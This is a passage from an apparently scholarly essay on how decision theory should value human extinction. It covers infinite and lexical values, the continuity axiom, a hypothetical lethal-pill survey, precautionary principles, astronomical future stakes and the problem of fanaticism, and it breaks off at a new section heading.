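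*The Relatively Infinite Value of the Environment* (Bartha and DesRoches, 2017) uses the term "discrimination" for one difficulty with infinite values. Saving a large region of habitat is better than saving a small one, but decision theory treats them as equal if both are infinitely valuable. Colyvan and colleagues give the example of mangrove forests. Assigning them infinite value would leave managers no reason to protect a larger area rather than a smaller one.

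The other difficulty is that infinite values make differences in probability irrelevant. If an endangered species is infinitely valuable, a plan that will almost certainly save it has the same expected value as a plan that almost certainly won't. Colyvan and colleagues point out that doing nothing would be just as good, since the species might survive anyway.

Swamping affects policies A, B and C. Discrimination is also a problem, because although extinction doesn't come in degrees, as habitat loss does, it can happen sooner or later. If it is infinitely bad whenever it happens, dying out next year is no worse than dying out in a billion years. And if Ng is right that humanity cannot last forever, every policy is certain to end in an infinite loss, and delaying it is worth nothing. Counting only extinction before a certain date as infinitely bad would make extinction one day before that date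 infinitely worse than extinction one day after it.

Colyvan and colleagues also ask how anyone could know that something has infinite value. If its value is intrinsic, meaning independent of its use to anyone, they doubt that people could know it. If its value depends on what people care about, their behavior is evidence that it isn't infinite, because they do not give up large finite sums for a slight chance of saving a species. This is their weakest objection, because the doubt about intrinsic value applies equally to finite values, and the appeal to behavior, like Nordhaus's, shows only what people do.

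Their distinction between infinite values and incommensurable ones, which nobody can compare, is more useful. We can easily compare an infinite value with others because it is greater than every finite value and equal to every other infinite one. The "measureless" worth that Schell claimed for mankind is probably closer to incommensurable than to infinite.

Colyvan and colleagues think economists do often undervalue nature, and that the remedy is to measure its value more completely. Bartha and DesRoches are more hopeful about using infinite values. They argue that relative infinity, which compares outcomes in pairs, avoids both difficulties.

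### The continuity axiom

The standard argument for maximizing expected value is based on a theorem. If a person's preferences satisfy certain conditions, we can assign utilities to outcomes so that she always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. One of these conditions, the continuity axiom, requires that for any middling outcome, she is indifferent between it and some gamble between a better outcome and a worse one.

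Suppose great prosperity has a utility of 100, ordinary survival has a utility of 0, and extinction has a utility of −1,000,000. A gamble with a probability *q* of extinction, and prosperity otherwise, is worth

100 × (1 − *q*) − 1,000,000 × *q*.

This is zero when *q* is 1 in 10,001, so at that risk the gamble and ordinary survival are equally good. The gamble is better at any lower risk and worse at any higher one.

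If we instead value extinction at minus infinity, no such balance exists. The gamble is worth 100 when *q* is zero and minus infinity when *q* is above zero. It is never worth 0, so the axiom fails. Edward McClennen saw the same difficulty in Pascal's Wager: people who put an infinite utility into an expected-value sum rely on a rule while rejecting one of the conditions that justify it.

Bartha shows that infinite utilities violate two other conditions. The first is that, between gambles with the same possible outcomes, a person should prefer the one with the higher chance of the better outcome. If A, B and C all offered the same benefit, this condition would favor C, but all three have an expected value of minus infinity. The second is that she should prefer a gamble if it replaces one of the outcomes with something better. Eliminating malaria as part of policy C is an improvement of this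 kind, but it adds nothing to an expected value of minus infinity.

The usual argument for continuity is that people routinely risk their lives for small gains, such as when they cross a busy road to buy a sandwich. Colyvan and colleagues observe that societies also trade safety for convenience and profit, so even human life does not have infinite value in practice. They think it reasonable to insist that "trade-offs between all outcomes must be possible", which is roughly what the continuity axiom requires.

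Most people prefer five cents to two cents, and two cents to death. Continuity then implies that they should accept some tiny risk of death to get five cents instead of two, a conclusion that the economist Kenneth Arrow admitted might seem "outrageous at first blush". In *Valuing life*, Chanel and Chichilnisky (2011) calculate that if preventing a death is worth $5.5 million, three extra cents justify a risk of about one in 183 million. Arrow suggested replacing the few cents with a billion dollars, which makes it much easier to believe that some risk would be worth taking. Everyday life also involves such risks, since someone who refused every risk of death for a small gain could never cross a road to buy a sandwich.

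### The pill experiment

Chanel and Chichilnisky tested the idea by asking people. In February 1998, members of a French research center in quantitative economics received an email about an imaginary game. They could swallow one of a billion identical pills, one of which was lethal. Anyone who survived would receive a million francs (€152,450), tax-free. Of the 64 people who answered, 33 said they would refuse.

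If people simply weighed the money against the risk, each refusal would imply that the person valued their own life at more than €152 trillion, about seven times the world's annual output at the time. The usual estimates of the value of a life were between $1.7 million and $7 million. Most of the participants had taken or taught graduate courses in statistics, so they presumably understood what one in a billion meant.

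In January 2009, Chanel and Chichilnisky put the question to 57 of the original participants and 63 newer members of the center. This time 77 of the 120 refused. Fifteen of the 57 had changed their minds, 12 of them from yes to no. Nine of the 15 had had children since 1998. One new parent did not want to add any risk that might hurt the children. Another participant switched from no to yes after deciding that everyday life involved much bigger risks for much smaller rewards.

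The experiment asked about only one probability, one in a billion, so it does not show how many people would refuse however small the probability was. Such people would also have refused at one in a billion, so they made up at most 52 percent of the participants in 1998 and 64 percent in 2009. The true share was probably lower. Three participants said the sum was not big enough, which suggests that more money might have persuaded them.

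Blasco and Chichilnisky (2018), in *Risk aversion and Catastrophic risks*, state that some participants would have refused the pill however small the risk, but give no number. They also find that ordinary risk aversion could explain other refusals. If extra money matters less to people as they get richer, they can turn down the pill even if they value their lives at only a few million dollars. But risk aversion cannot explain refusal at every probability. As the risk falls toward zero, the expected utility of taking the pill approaches the utility of being alive with the extra money, which is greater than the utility of being alive without it, so the pill must be worth taking once the risk is small enough.

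To explain why some people would still refuse the pill, Blasco and Chichilnisky add a weight on the worst outcome that stays fixed as that outcome's probability falls. In their example, a life is worth $3 million and the reward is $220,000. Anyone who gives the worst outcome more than about 7 percent of the total weight will refuse the pill at every probability above zero. This rule breaks the continuity axiom but uses only finite numbers, so even a person who would never take the pill need not think that death is infinitely bad.

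People's attitudes to their own deaths are weak evidence about how bad extinction would be. The pill and the money were hypothetical, and all the participants worked at one research center. Some refused for the sake of their families, a reason that depends on other people surviving. Extinction would leave no family to grieve, but it would also prevent the future generations that one person's death leaves largely unaffected. A person could reasonably cross roads, ride motorcycles and take the pill, and still refuse any risk to the whole species.

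### Rejecting the axiom for extinction

Someone who gives lexical priority to avoiding extinction would reject the continuity axiom for extinction without contradicting herself. Her preferences are not circular, and she can compare any two policies. Bartha describes ways to represent such preferences mathematically, for example by giving each outcome two numbers, one for its most important value and one for everything else. The road-crossing argument doesn't refute her position, because it concerns the deaths of individuals.

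Someone who gives lexical priority to avoiding extinction, so that no other benefit can outweigh even a tiny increase in its risk, has to accept some unattractive choices. For example, she must oppose a vaccine program that would save a billion lives if it raises the risk of extinction very slightly. Many people will think this is a good reason to keep the continuity axiom, which rules out lexical priority, but that is a judgment about what matters and doesn't prove that she is inconsistent.

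Her position also doesn't justify giving extinction a utility of minus infinity. She rejects continuity but keeps the two other conditions that infinite utilities violate, so she prefers C to B and B to A, and she would be glad if C also eliminated malaria. Someone who calculates with minus infinity has no basis for any of these preferences.

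## Giving extinction absolute priority by other means

A planner can put survival first without treating extinction as an infinite loss. She gives each policy two scores and compares the second only when the first scores are equal. Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, sets out a rule of this kind, which Bartha and DesRoches proposed for catastrophes in general. When the rule is applied to extinction, the first score is −1 if humanity dies out and 0 if it doesn't, so its expected value is minus the probability of extinction. The second score is an ordinary utility for everything else.

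| Policy | Expected first score | Expected second score |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.2 | 400 |
| B | −0.01 | 297 |
| C | −0.00001 | about 100 |

C has the better first score, so it would beat A even if A's benefits were a million times larger. A version of C that also eliminated malaria would beat the original because its second score would be higher. Tossing a coin between A and C has a first score of about −0.1, which is worse than choosing C. An expected-value sum that counts extinction as minus infinity gives the wrong result for all three comparisons.

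Another repair is to use infinite numbers that behave more like ordinary ones. In John Conway's surreal numbers, ω is infinite and half of ω is smaller than ω. The hyperreal numbers also have this property. If extinction has a utility of −ω, then C is worth about −0.00001ω + 100 and B is worth −0.01ω + 297, so C is better. Bartha shares Hájek's complaint that any such number is arbitrary, because ω + 1 is larger still. This is a problem for Pascal, who thought nothing could surpass salvation, but less of one here, since extinction need not be the worst outcome imaginable. A more serious worry is that it's unclear what the number means. We can find out how bad a person thinks a finite loss is by asking which gambles she would accept, but if extinction is the only infinite loss, her choices between gambles won't show whether she rates it at −ω or −2ω.

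### Relative utilities

Bartha's own solution is to compare three outcomes at a time. He writes U(X, Y; Z) for the utility of X relative to Y, measured from a base-point Z that is no better than either of them. When all utilities are finite, this is a ratio of two distances:

U(X, Y; Z) = [u(X) − u(Z)] / [u(Y) − u(Z)].

Suppose again that great prosperity has a utility of 100, ordinary survival 0 and extinction −1,000,000. With extinction as the base-point, the utility of ordinary survival relative to prosperity is 1,000,000/1,000,100, or about 0.9999. A gamble between prosperity and extinction would be exactly as good as ordinary survival if the chance of prosperity were this same number.

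Bartha uses that chance to define relative utility for people who reject the continuity axiom. Suppose a person prefers X to Y and Y to Z, and is offered a gamble between X and Z. She prefers Y when the chance of X is below some threshold, α, and prefers the gamble when it is above α. U(Y, X; Z) is α, and U(X, Y; Z) is 1/α. If she finds the gamble at least as good as Y at any nonzero chance of X, then α is zero and X has infinite utility relative to Y. The definition uses only her preferences between gambles, so it doesn't require multiplying by infinity.

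For the three policies, we can take extinction as the base-point and compare each outcome with the best one, survival with A's benefit of 500. Someone who gives survival lexical priority would not accept any risk of extinction to raise the benefit from 100 to 500. For her, α is therefore 1, and survival has a relative utility of 1 whether the benefit is 100, 300 or 500. Extinction has a relative utility of 0. Bartha proves that the relative utility of a gamble is the average of its outcomes' relative utilities, weighted by their probabilities, so A scores 0.8, B 0.99 and C 0.99999. His rule is to "maximize expected utility relative to the best outcome", which means choosing C.

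These scores don't depend on the size of the benefits, so C with malaria eliminated also scores 0.99999. We can separate the two versions by changing the base-point to a policy with C's extinction risk and no benefits. If eliminating malaria adds 50 units, the original C has a utility of 100/150, or two-thirds, relative to the improved version.

Relative utilities and the two-score rule agree here because they represent the same preferences. Neither gives anyone a new reason to hold those preferences, and so to put survival first, and Bartha doesn't claim to have found one. He takes Pascal's problem to be making sense of the preferences Pascal already has, which is separate from persuading other people.

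### From the ozone layer to the species

Bartha and DesRoches used relative utilities to defend the priority of nature against the problems of discrimination and swamping. In *On the Concept and Conservation of Critical Natural Capital*, DesRoches (2020) applies relative utilities to the parts of the environment that people cannot live without, such as water. If chemists invented a substance that did everything water does for the body, water would no longer be critical.

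In one example, saving half the ozone layer and saving all of it are both infinitely better than losing it. A planner with these preferences will not risk losing the whole layer for a chance to save all of it instead of half. But if at least a quarter is sure to survive, she may gamble, because none of the possible outcomes is infinitely better than another. She can also prefer a plan with a 1 percent chance of losing the layer to one with a 95 percent chance, whereas a planner who used absolute infinite values could make neither judgment.

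Deciding what deserves absolute priority is difficult. DesRoches supposes that the critical parts of nature are those on a list of planetary limits by the earth scientist Johan Rockström and his colleagues. One of those limits is a carbon dioxide concentration of 350 parts per million, but they reported an actual concentration of 387, so people had already passed the limit and survived. DesRoches's final definition requires only a non-trivial chance that some members of the group would die. Plenty of things meet that standard without threatening the species, and a planner who gave them all absolute priority would have a long list of things she could never trade.

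Damage to the ozone layer also comes in degrees. If losing all of it is infinitely worse than keeping a quarter, then somewhere in between a very small further loss must make an infinite difference. Stefánsson illustrates this problem with an example from the coronavirus pandemic. Suppose a government decides that no economic gain could justify *x* patients needing intensive care, though a large enough gain could justify *x* − 1. All its advisers agree that avoiding a lockdown would lead to at most *x* − 1 patients, but then an unreliable expert predicts *x*. There is some chance that he is right, so the lexical rule now requires a lockdown, however large the economic loss. The government could treat the threshold as vague, but Stefánsson argues that it would then either have circular preferences, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, or be forbidden to choose any option.

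Extinction may escape this problem, because a species that almost died out is still there. Stefánsson grants this for the sake of argument, but notes a reviewer's doubt that if extinction is bad because fewer people will ever live, the harm does come in degrees. A similar doubt arises if re-engineered descendants replace present-day humans, because whether humanity had died out would depend on how much they kept of what people value. Someone who gives extinction absolute priority would have to say exactly how much is enough, and a tiny change that crossed that line would outweigh everything else.

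### When nothing else counts

The second score matters only if two policies have exactly the same extinction risk, which almost never happens, because nearly anything a government does will change the risk slightly. A new hospital might save a child who grows up to prevent a pandemic, or to start one. If building it changes the probability of extinction even in the fifteenth decimal place, its effect on everybody else's health has no influence on the decision.

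Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, gives a parallel case. Some philosophers think that an artistic masterpiece is worth more than any number of smaller benefits. If so, and if even the slightest chance of a masterpiece counts, all charitable money should go to training artists and none to the poor, because almost anyone has some chance of producing a masterpiece. If preventing extinction had the same priority, all spending would go to reducing the risk of extinction, except what was needed to keep the effort going.

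Suppose permanent surveillance of everyone on Earth would lower the probability of extinction by one part in 10¹⁵. If we count only the eight billion or so people now alive, this saves an expected 0.000008 lives. Lexical priority requires the surveillance anyway, even if it would make everyone miserable for as long as the species lasted. A defender could reply that miserable people are more likely to start wars, which would raise the risk again. That may be right, but their misery would then count against the surveillance only because it made extinction more likely. And since nobody can measure a risk to fifteen decimal places, the decision would in practice depend on errors in the estimates.

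Ties are rare unless humanity cannot last forever. In that case, every policy is certain to end in extinction eventually, so all policies tie on the first score and survival has no priority. The planner therefore needs a cut-off date, which is as arbitrary as it was for an infinite loss.

Ng considers lexical orderings irrational. Their defenders had asked whether any number of trinkets would persuade a starving laborer to give up a bowl of rice. Ng agrees that the answer may well be no, but a truly lexical preference would mean that no number of trinkets could persuade him to give up even the smallest crumb of a single grain. The same objection applies to extinction because, although extinction itself is all or nothing, its probability can change by tiny amounts.

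A defender might answer that a crumb of rice feeds nobody, whereas even the smallest chance of extinction is a chance of losing everything. That is a good reason to give the chance a great deal of weight, but not to let it outweigh everything else once it is a trillion times smaller.

Ng accepts that a lexical ordering can be a reasonable approximation when one consideration is enormously more important than another. Bartha and DesRoches defend their rule on similar practical grounds. They argue that officials may not know the probabilities and utilities well enough to calculate expected value, and that avoiding catastrophe may always be the better option in the choices officials realistically face. Stefánsson finds it very hard to believe that the true ranking is lexical, but agrees that people who use the rule may sometimes do better than those who attempt a full calculation.

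Suppose extinction is a finite loss of a million units, and the benefits of the available policies differ by at most 400 units. The safer policy is then better whenever the risks of extinction differ by more than about one in 2,500. In those cases the lexical rule is a useful shortcut that always gives the right answer. But this defense of the rule does not support worldwide surveillance to reduce the risk by one part in 10¹⁵.

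### Partial concern for the future

Infinite expected welfare also creates a dilemma for Ng's partly selfish generation, which has to protect its successors' existence as strictly as a perfectly moral one would. It might try to favor itself by accepting some risk, such as a 0.1 percent chance of destroying the future, in return for 1,000 units of its own welfare.

This tradeoff conflicts with the choices the present generation makes under certainty. Suppose it will give up one unit of its own welfare whenever later generations would gain at least three. In the risky choice, it gives up an infinite amount of expected future welfare for 1,000 units of its own, so it treats that infinite amount as worth no more than 3,000 units.

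Ng shows that the generation and its successors could both gain if it raised both of its thresholds. It could insist that later generations gain a million units, instead of three, before it gives up one of its own. That would make it better off and its successors worse off by a finite amount. It could also insist on slightly more than 1,000 before accepting the 0.1 percent risk. That would make it slightly worse off, but its successors would face less danger, which is worth an infinite amount to them. The same argument applies to the new thresholds and to any other finite ones the generation might choose.

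The generation could instead put its own welfare first and consider the future only when its options are equally good for itself. Ng rejects this too, because it is another lexical ordering. People who care about the future at all should be willing to give up something for a large enough improvement in it, and people who don't care have no reason to break ties in its favor.

Ng thinks the dilemma disappears if expected future welfare is finite. Someone who gives survival lexical priority can also avoid the inconsistency, since her rule doesn't depend on infinite welfare. But the rule gives a partly selfish generation strange duties. That generation would have to impoverish itself to make its descendants' existence one part in 10¹⁵ more likely, but could then refuse a small sacrifice that would save them from centuries of hunger.

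### Ignoring small risks

An obvious way to make lexical priority less demanding is to ignore risks below some level. For example, avoiding extinction might have absolute priority only when a project raises the probability of avoiding it by at least one in 100,000. Below that threshold, officials would weigh costs and benefits as usual, so they could build hospitals without worrying about tiny effects on the probability of extinction.

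Now suppose they consider a thousand projects, each of which adds one in a million. Every project is well below the threshold, and every one has benefits that justify it on ordinary grounds. If the risks are independent, the thousand projects together add

1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.001,

or about one in 1,000, which is a hundred times the threshold. Officials who consider the projects one at a time will approve them all. If the same projects arrive as a single package, the officials must reject it, whatever its benefits.

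The philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised the problem of risk for absolute moral prohibitions, and Huemer extends it to lexical priorities in general. He thinks a probability threshold violates the plausible principle that if each of two actions is right whether or not you do the other, doing both is right. Criminal trials raise the same difficulty. If courts must never knowingly punish an innocent person, but may convict when they are nearly certain of guilt, each conviction can be permissible even though the system as a whole is virtually certain to punish some innocent people.

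Officials could apply the threshold to the combined risk of everything they approve. The first nine projects would then pass, and the tenth would be forbidden because it brought the total to one in 100,000. A cure for cancer could be rejected only because it was proposed tenth. Officials would also have to choose the period the total covers, since a yearly limit allows a hundred times as much risk over a century as the same limit per century. And they would have to leave out existing risks, because Ng's guess of 0.01 percent a year for the overall risk of extinction is already ten times the threshold.

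Another option is to forbid only acts intended to cause extinction. This would allow people to build a nuclear power station, since they don't intend that outcome. Huemer discusses this kind of restriction for absolute duties not to harm the innocent, and reports Jackson and Smith's doubt that people can be completely certain of their own intentions. A simpler objection in the case of extinction is that most of the dangers that worry planners are accidents or side effects, and a rule about intentions offers no guidance on those.

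In *Morality, Uncertainty*, Lee-Stronach defends absolute constraints against this criticism. He argues that the debate has conflated several kinds of moral theory, and he proves which of them can give acceptable verdicts under risk. In a paper with Seth Lazar, he also argues that people with absolute priorities can use orthodox expected utility theory to answer their critics.

One way is to cap the value of everything else. Suppose extinction is a loss of a million units, and all other goods together can never be worth more than 100. No amount of prosperity could then make up for certain extinction, so survival has absolute priority when outcomes are certain. But a project that adds a one-in-a-million risk of extinction is worthwhile if it brings more than about one unit of benefit. The thousand projects cannot all be worthwhile, because 100 units could justify an extra risk of at most about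 one in 10,000. As total benefits approach the cap, each new project adds less, and eventually the officials should stop approving them. Huemer's principle is no longer a problem, because the value of one project depends on how many others have gone ahead.

This is the best of the replies, but it gives up the lexical priority of preventing extinction when outcomes are uncertain. The planner now accepts small risks of extinction in exchange for other benefits, and her preferences satisfy the continuity axiom. She also needs a reason to think that the value of everything else has an upper limit far below the loss from extinction.

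### When caution is dangerous too

People who want to rule out catastrophic risks often appeal to the precautionary principle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* summarizes the basic idea as "better safe than sorry", meaning that regulators should act before they have proof of harm, as they failed to do with asbestos. A simple version for extinction would forbid anything that might end the species.

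Suppose a government is considering research on dangerous viruses, and a laboratory accident might release one that kills everyone. If the government bans the research, a virus from some other source might kill everyone because nobody has developed a vaccine. The simple principle forbids both the research and the ban. Neil Manson made this objection by comparing the principle with Pascal's Wager, where some other god might punish people who wager. If a bare possibility of catastrophe is enough to justify a remedy, it is also enough to forbid any remedy that might cause one. Jonas's prohibition on gambling with humanity's existence has the same problem when every option carries some risk of extinction.

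In *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning*, the philosopher Rupert Read denies that precaution leads to paralysis. He points out that someone who stays at home forever to avoid being hit by a car isn't being cautious, because their health will suffer from lack of exercise. Read thinks we should consider all the dangers together and ask which course is safer on balance. He doubts that people can usually settle this by calculation, and would rely more on experience, values and practical judgment.

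That works well for crossing the road, because people know a lot about traffic and idleness. Read also argues that detailed models are unnecessary when an activity has a small possible benefit and an open-ended possible harm, as he thinks greenhouse gas emissions do. But virus research might cause extinction or prevent it, so the possible harm is open-ended whether or not the government funds it. The government needs some idea of which danger is greater, and nobody has experience of human extinction to draw on.

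Stephen Gardiner proposed a narrower principle, under which people should choose the option with the least bad worst outcome only if they have no reliable probabilities, they care little about gains beyond what that option guarantees, and the other options have unacceptable possible outcomes. The dangers must also be realistic. These conditions exclude far-fetched threats and make the principle much easier to defend. But it requires an option whose worst realistic outcome is acceptable. If both funding and banning the research could realistically end in extinction, their worst outcomes are equally bad, and the principle gives no reason to choose one over the other.

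Bartha and DesRoches's lexical model does better here because it compares the overall probability of catastrophe under each option. If the research would add two chances in a billion of catastrophe and remove five, the government should fund it. Steel and Bartha, in *Trade‐offs and the precautionary principle* (2023), extend the model to cases where efforts to prevent different catastrophes need the same resources. When the catastrophes are equally bad, the aim is to minimize the expected number of them. For extinction, which can happen only once, this means minimizing the probability that any of the dangers causes it.

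This answers Martin's complaint that treating extinction as infinitely bad doesn't help people decide which danger to work on. Suppose a government could use its budget to reduce the risk from engineered viruses from 1 percent to 0.9 percent, or to reduce the risk from supervolcanoes from 0.01 percent to zero. It should spend the money on the viruses, even though it could eliminate the other danger.

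But the model needs probabilities, or at least a judgment about which probability is higher. If experts disagree about whether virus research raises or lowers the overall risk, the government cannot choose on the first score. It cannot move on to the second score either, because it has no reason to think the first scores are exactly equal. It is paralyzed again, this time because it doesn't know enough. If it instead uses its best guess, however shaky, a guess that differs from zero by even one part in 10¹⁵ will override every other consideration.

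### Rival absolutes

People have also given absolute priority to things other than avoiding extinction, and Huemer lists several. Kant thought we must keep our promises whatever the consequences, and Cardinal Newman held that a single venial sin was worse than any amount of worldly suffering. A person can give lexical priority to avoiding extinction or to avoiding sin, but if she gives it to both, she will have no way to choose when they conflict.

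For planners, extreme suffering is the most important rival to extinction for absolute priority. Some people think no benefit could make up for a future in which vast numbers of people or animals live in torment. In *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, Knutsson (2025) argues that efforts to prevent extinction should generally be limited to those that don't increase the risk of severe suffering on a large scale, though he does not propose a lexical rule. Preventing wars meets this condition because it can reduce both dangers.

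Knutsson's argument starts from the ethics of imposing risks on others. We may drive a little too fast to get an injured stranger to the hospital, but we may not put pedestrians in the same danger just to intensify someone's pleasure. Knutsson thinks that risking terrible futures for the sake of happy ones resembles the second case. The victims would not have consented, and they would probably be different people from those who would have enjoyed the better future. He also doubts that happiness has any positive value, though he says his analysis does not simply apply that view. Someone who thinks happy lives are worth creating can agree that imposing a risk needs justification and still believe that a good enough future justifies it.

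A planner who gives absolute priority to preventing extinction cannot compromise with one who gives it to preventing vast suffering when the two goals conflict. Suppose one policy carries a 1 percent risk of extinction and a 0.1 percent risk of vast suffering, while another carries a 0.8 percent risk of extinction and a 0.2 percent risk of vast suffering. The first planner must choose the second policy, and the second planner must choose the first. Each could use the other's concern as a tie-breaker, but ties are so rare that this would almost never affect a decision. A strict enough rule against suffering could even favor extinction, since an extinct species can no longer cause or endure suffering.

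A precaution can also be a moral disaster. Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne (2023) consider rules that barred men who have sex with men from donating blood because HIV was more common among them. The rules were meant to prevent infections, but they may also have been discriminatory. Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne extend the lexical model to include such "ethical catastrophes". Worldwide surveillance to prevent extinction would be an obvious candidate.

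A planner could put extinction and vast suffering on the same level and minimize their expected number, as Steel and Bartha do with equally bad catastrophes. The first policy has an expected 0.011 catastrophes and the second has 0.010, so she should choose the second. But if she thinks vast suffering is three times as bad as extinction, the weighted totals become 0.013 and 0.014, and she should choose the first. To decide between the policies, she has to say how much risk of one absolute evil she would accept to reduce the risk of the other by a given amount.

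## Very large but finite values for survival

Anyone who can say how much extinction risk she would accept to avoid some other evil is treating extinction as a finite loss. To estimate its size, most writers look at what extinction would prevent. The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a bigger difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars, but he thought the difference between the two wars was far bigger. Civilization is a few thousand years old, and the Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years, so killing the last 1 percent could prevent nearly all of human history.

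Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* quotes this comparison and estimates how many future lives are at stake. If Earth can support a billion people at a time for a billion years, and each lives for about a century, the future holds 10¹⁶ lives. A war that killed 99 percent of today's eight billion people would take 7.9 billion lives, but if the survivors rebuilt, most of those future lives would still happen. Killing the other 80 million people would prevent them, and the loss would be more than a million times as many lives as the war had taken.

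Bostrom assumes that lives usually have positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that it makes no difference when a life occurs or whether the person exists yet. He offers these as simplifications and doesn't defend them. If we grant them, a project that cuts the risk of extinction by one in a million is worth

10¹⁶ × 0.000001 = 10¹⁰ lives,

which is more than everyone now alive. The sum also assumes that humanity, once past this danger, gets its whole billion years, and Thorstad, in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that estimates of this kind are inflated.

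### Trade-offs, and how they disappear again

A planner who values human survival at 10¹⁶ lives can still reject some safety measures. Under lexical priority, she would have to put everyone on Earth under permanent surveillance if that lowered the risk of extinction by one part in 10¹⁵. At her finite value, the surveillance saves an expected ten lives, too few to justify making billions of people miserable. She can also approve a vaccine program that saves a billion lives, as long as it raises the risk of extinction by less than one in ten million.

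Bostrom nevertheless recommends a rule that sounds lexical. His "maxipok" rule is to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. But he calls it a rule of thumb at best, because people have other moral ends too. He also distinguishes it from maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case. Since no option removes every danger, the worst case is always extinction, so maximin implies that we should do whatever is most enjoyable if the end is near, such as partying. Bostrom takes this implication as a reason to reject maximin.

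An existential catastrophe need not involve extinction. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, already included any event that would "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life from Earth. A species that lived on forever with only simple tools would have suffered such a catastrophe, so maxipok counts against a permanent retreat to simple tools even if no other plan has a lower risk of extinction. People who care only about avoiding extinction therefore can't adopt the rule unchanged.

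The trade-offs also depend on using the smallest of Bostrom's estimates. If people settle other star systems, he estimates that the future would contain at least 10³⁴ years of human life. If most future minds run on computers, it could contain 10⁵⁴ years, or 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. With 10⁵² lives at stake, the planner must reject the vaccine program if it raises the risk of extinction by even one in 10⁴³, so in practice survival again has lexical priority.

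Doubting the larger figure barely weakens the argument. Bostrom says that even if the figure has only a 1 percent chance of being right, lowering the probability of extinction by just 10⁻²⁰ would do as much good as saving 10²⁰ lives. Multiplying his own figures gives 10³⁰, which is ten billion times more. An error that large makes no difference to his conclusion, which ought to worry anyone who hoped that finite numbers would keep the argument under control.

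### The price of a pint

Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* illustrates what such numbers can imply. A stranger in a pub asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint. He claims that a secret organization is about to release a plague that will kill everyone, and that the brewery also develops vaccines but needs another £2 to keep the electricity on. The descendant gives the plague a one-in-a-billion chance of being real and the rest of the story one in a million, for a combined probability of one in 10¹⁵. With 10¹⁶ future lives at stake, buying the pint would save an expected ten lives.

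Pascal replies that he sees a 99 percent chance of humanity dying out later anyway, which cuts the value of the pint to a tenth of a life. That is still worth far more than £2, so he pays.

The stranger then points out that Pascal's other choices have the same problem. If Pascal drives to one shop, he might crash into an envoy who is about to prevent a nuclear war. If he drives to the other, its bright orange packaging might make some future leader slightly more irritable. Pascal suggests that these possible effects cancel out. The stranger answers that they need not cancel exactly, and that even the smallest difference determines which choice is better.

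Pascal's suggestion is better than the stranger allows. Someone with no evidence about which shop is safer can reasonably treat the risks as equal and buy groceries where they are cheapest. But any evidence that one shop is safer, even a rumor about the envoy's route, would outweigh the price of the groceries. The suggestion also doesn't help with the pint, because in that case Pascal does think that paying is slightly safer.

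### The devil's tickets

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that this difficulty doesn't arise only from multiplying probabilities by values. Suppose you are dying and have a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. He then offers a hundred years with probability 0.999², and continues making offers, each time multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Each swap looks worthwhile. But after 50,000 swaps, you hold a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, so you will almost certainly die without gaining any time.

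There are only three ways to respond. You can accept that the last ticket is the best, which is fanaticism, or what Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. A fanatic holds that for any finite prize and any probability above zero, some larger finite prize at that probability is better than the first prize for certain. You can instead be timid and refuse one of the swaps, which means that at some point a tiny drop in probability outweighs any increase in the prize. Or you can give up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. You could then welcome every swap and still think the last ticket worse than the first. Beckstead and Thomas mostly set this option aside. Its obvious drawback for a planner is that she can never pick the best ticket, because every ticket in the series is worse than some other.

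A planner who gives survival lexical priority is timid, because she rejects any other gain, however large, if it makes survival even slightly less likely. If she instead values survival by counting future lives, with no upper limit, and maximizes expected value, she is fanatical, because she would give up any sure finite benefit for a tiny chance of enough future lives.

A planner who is fanatical about finite prizes must also be fanatical about infinite ones. Suppose she prefers a one-in-a-trillion chance of some vast finite future to a good future for certain. An endless future would be better still, so she must also prefer a one-in-a-trillion chance of that. The same holds for any probability above zero and any finite alternative. She may have given extinction a finite value to avoid infinities, but she faces them again if she sets no limit on the size of finite values and admits some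 chance of an endless future.

### In favor of fanaticism

Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, accepts conclusions that most people find absurd. In his main example, you can give $2,000 either to a charity that will certainly prevent one death from malaria or to research on computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research has a tiny chance, perhaps one in 10¹⁰⁰, of allowing infinitely many blissful lives. Fanaticism as he defines it requires only finite prizes, but it also favors the research.

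He distrusts the intuition that fanaticism is wrong, because people reason badly about small probabilities. Jurors are as ready to convict on fingerprint evidence with a one-in-100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a one-in-a-million chance. Many people consider an operation with a 1 percent risk of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. These findings weaken the intuition against fanaticism, but they don't support fanaticism itself.

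Wilkinson's better argument is about what people who reject fanaticism have to accept. Suppose a donor would give up saving one life for a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving 10,000. If she isn't a fanatic, she may have to refuse the same bet when both numbers of lives are a trillion times larger, even though the odds are the same. She could avoid this by never letting prizes below a certain probability threshold compete with prizes above it. But then an imperceptible change in the odds across that threshold would matter more than any number of lives.

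If additional good lives matter less when there have already been many, the right choice today could depend on how well people lived in ancient Egypt, so the non-fanatic may also have to consult historians. Wilkinson adds a further problem. The non-fanatic may know that she would rank two options the same way whatever the historians discovered, and still be unable to rank them that way now.

These are real drawbacks, but a position can be false even if rejecting it has drawbacks. A summary of Christian Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism* describes a middle position, permissivism, which allows some preferences to be incomplete. A planner could then decline to rank a sure good against a tiny chance of a vast one. She would not have to buy the pint, but permissivism would not help her decide whether to.

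### When the future has no expected value

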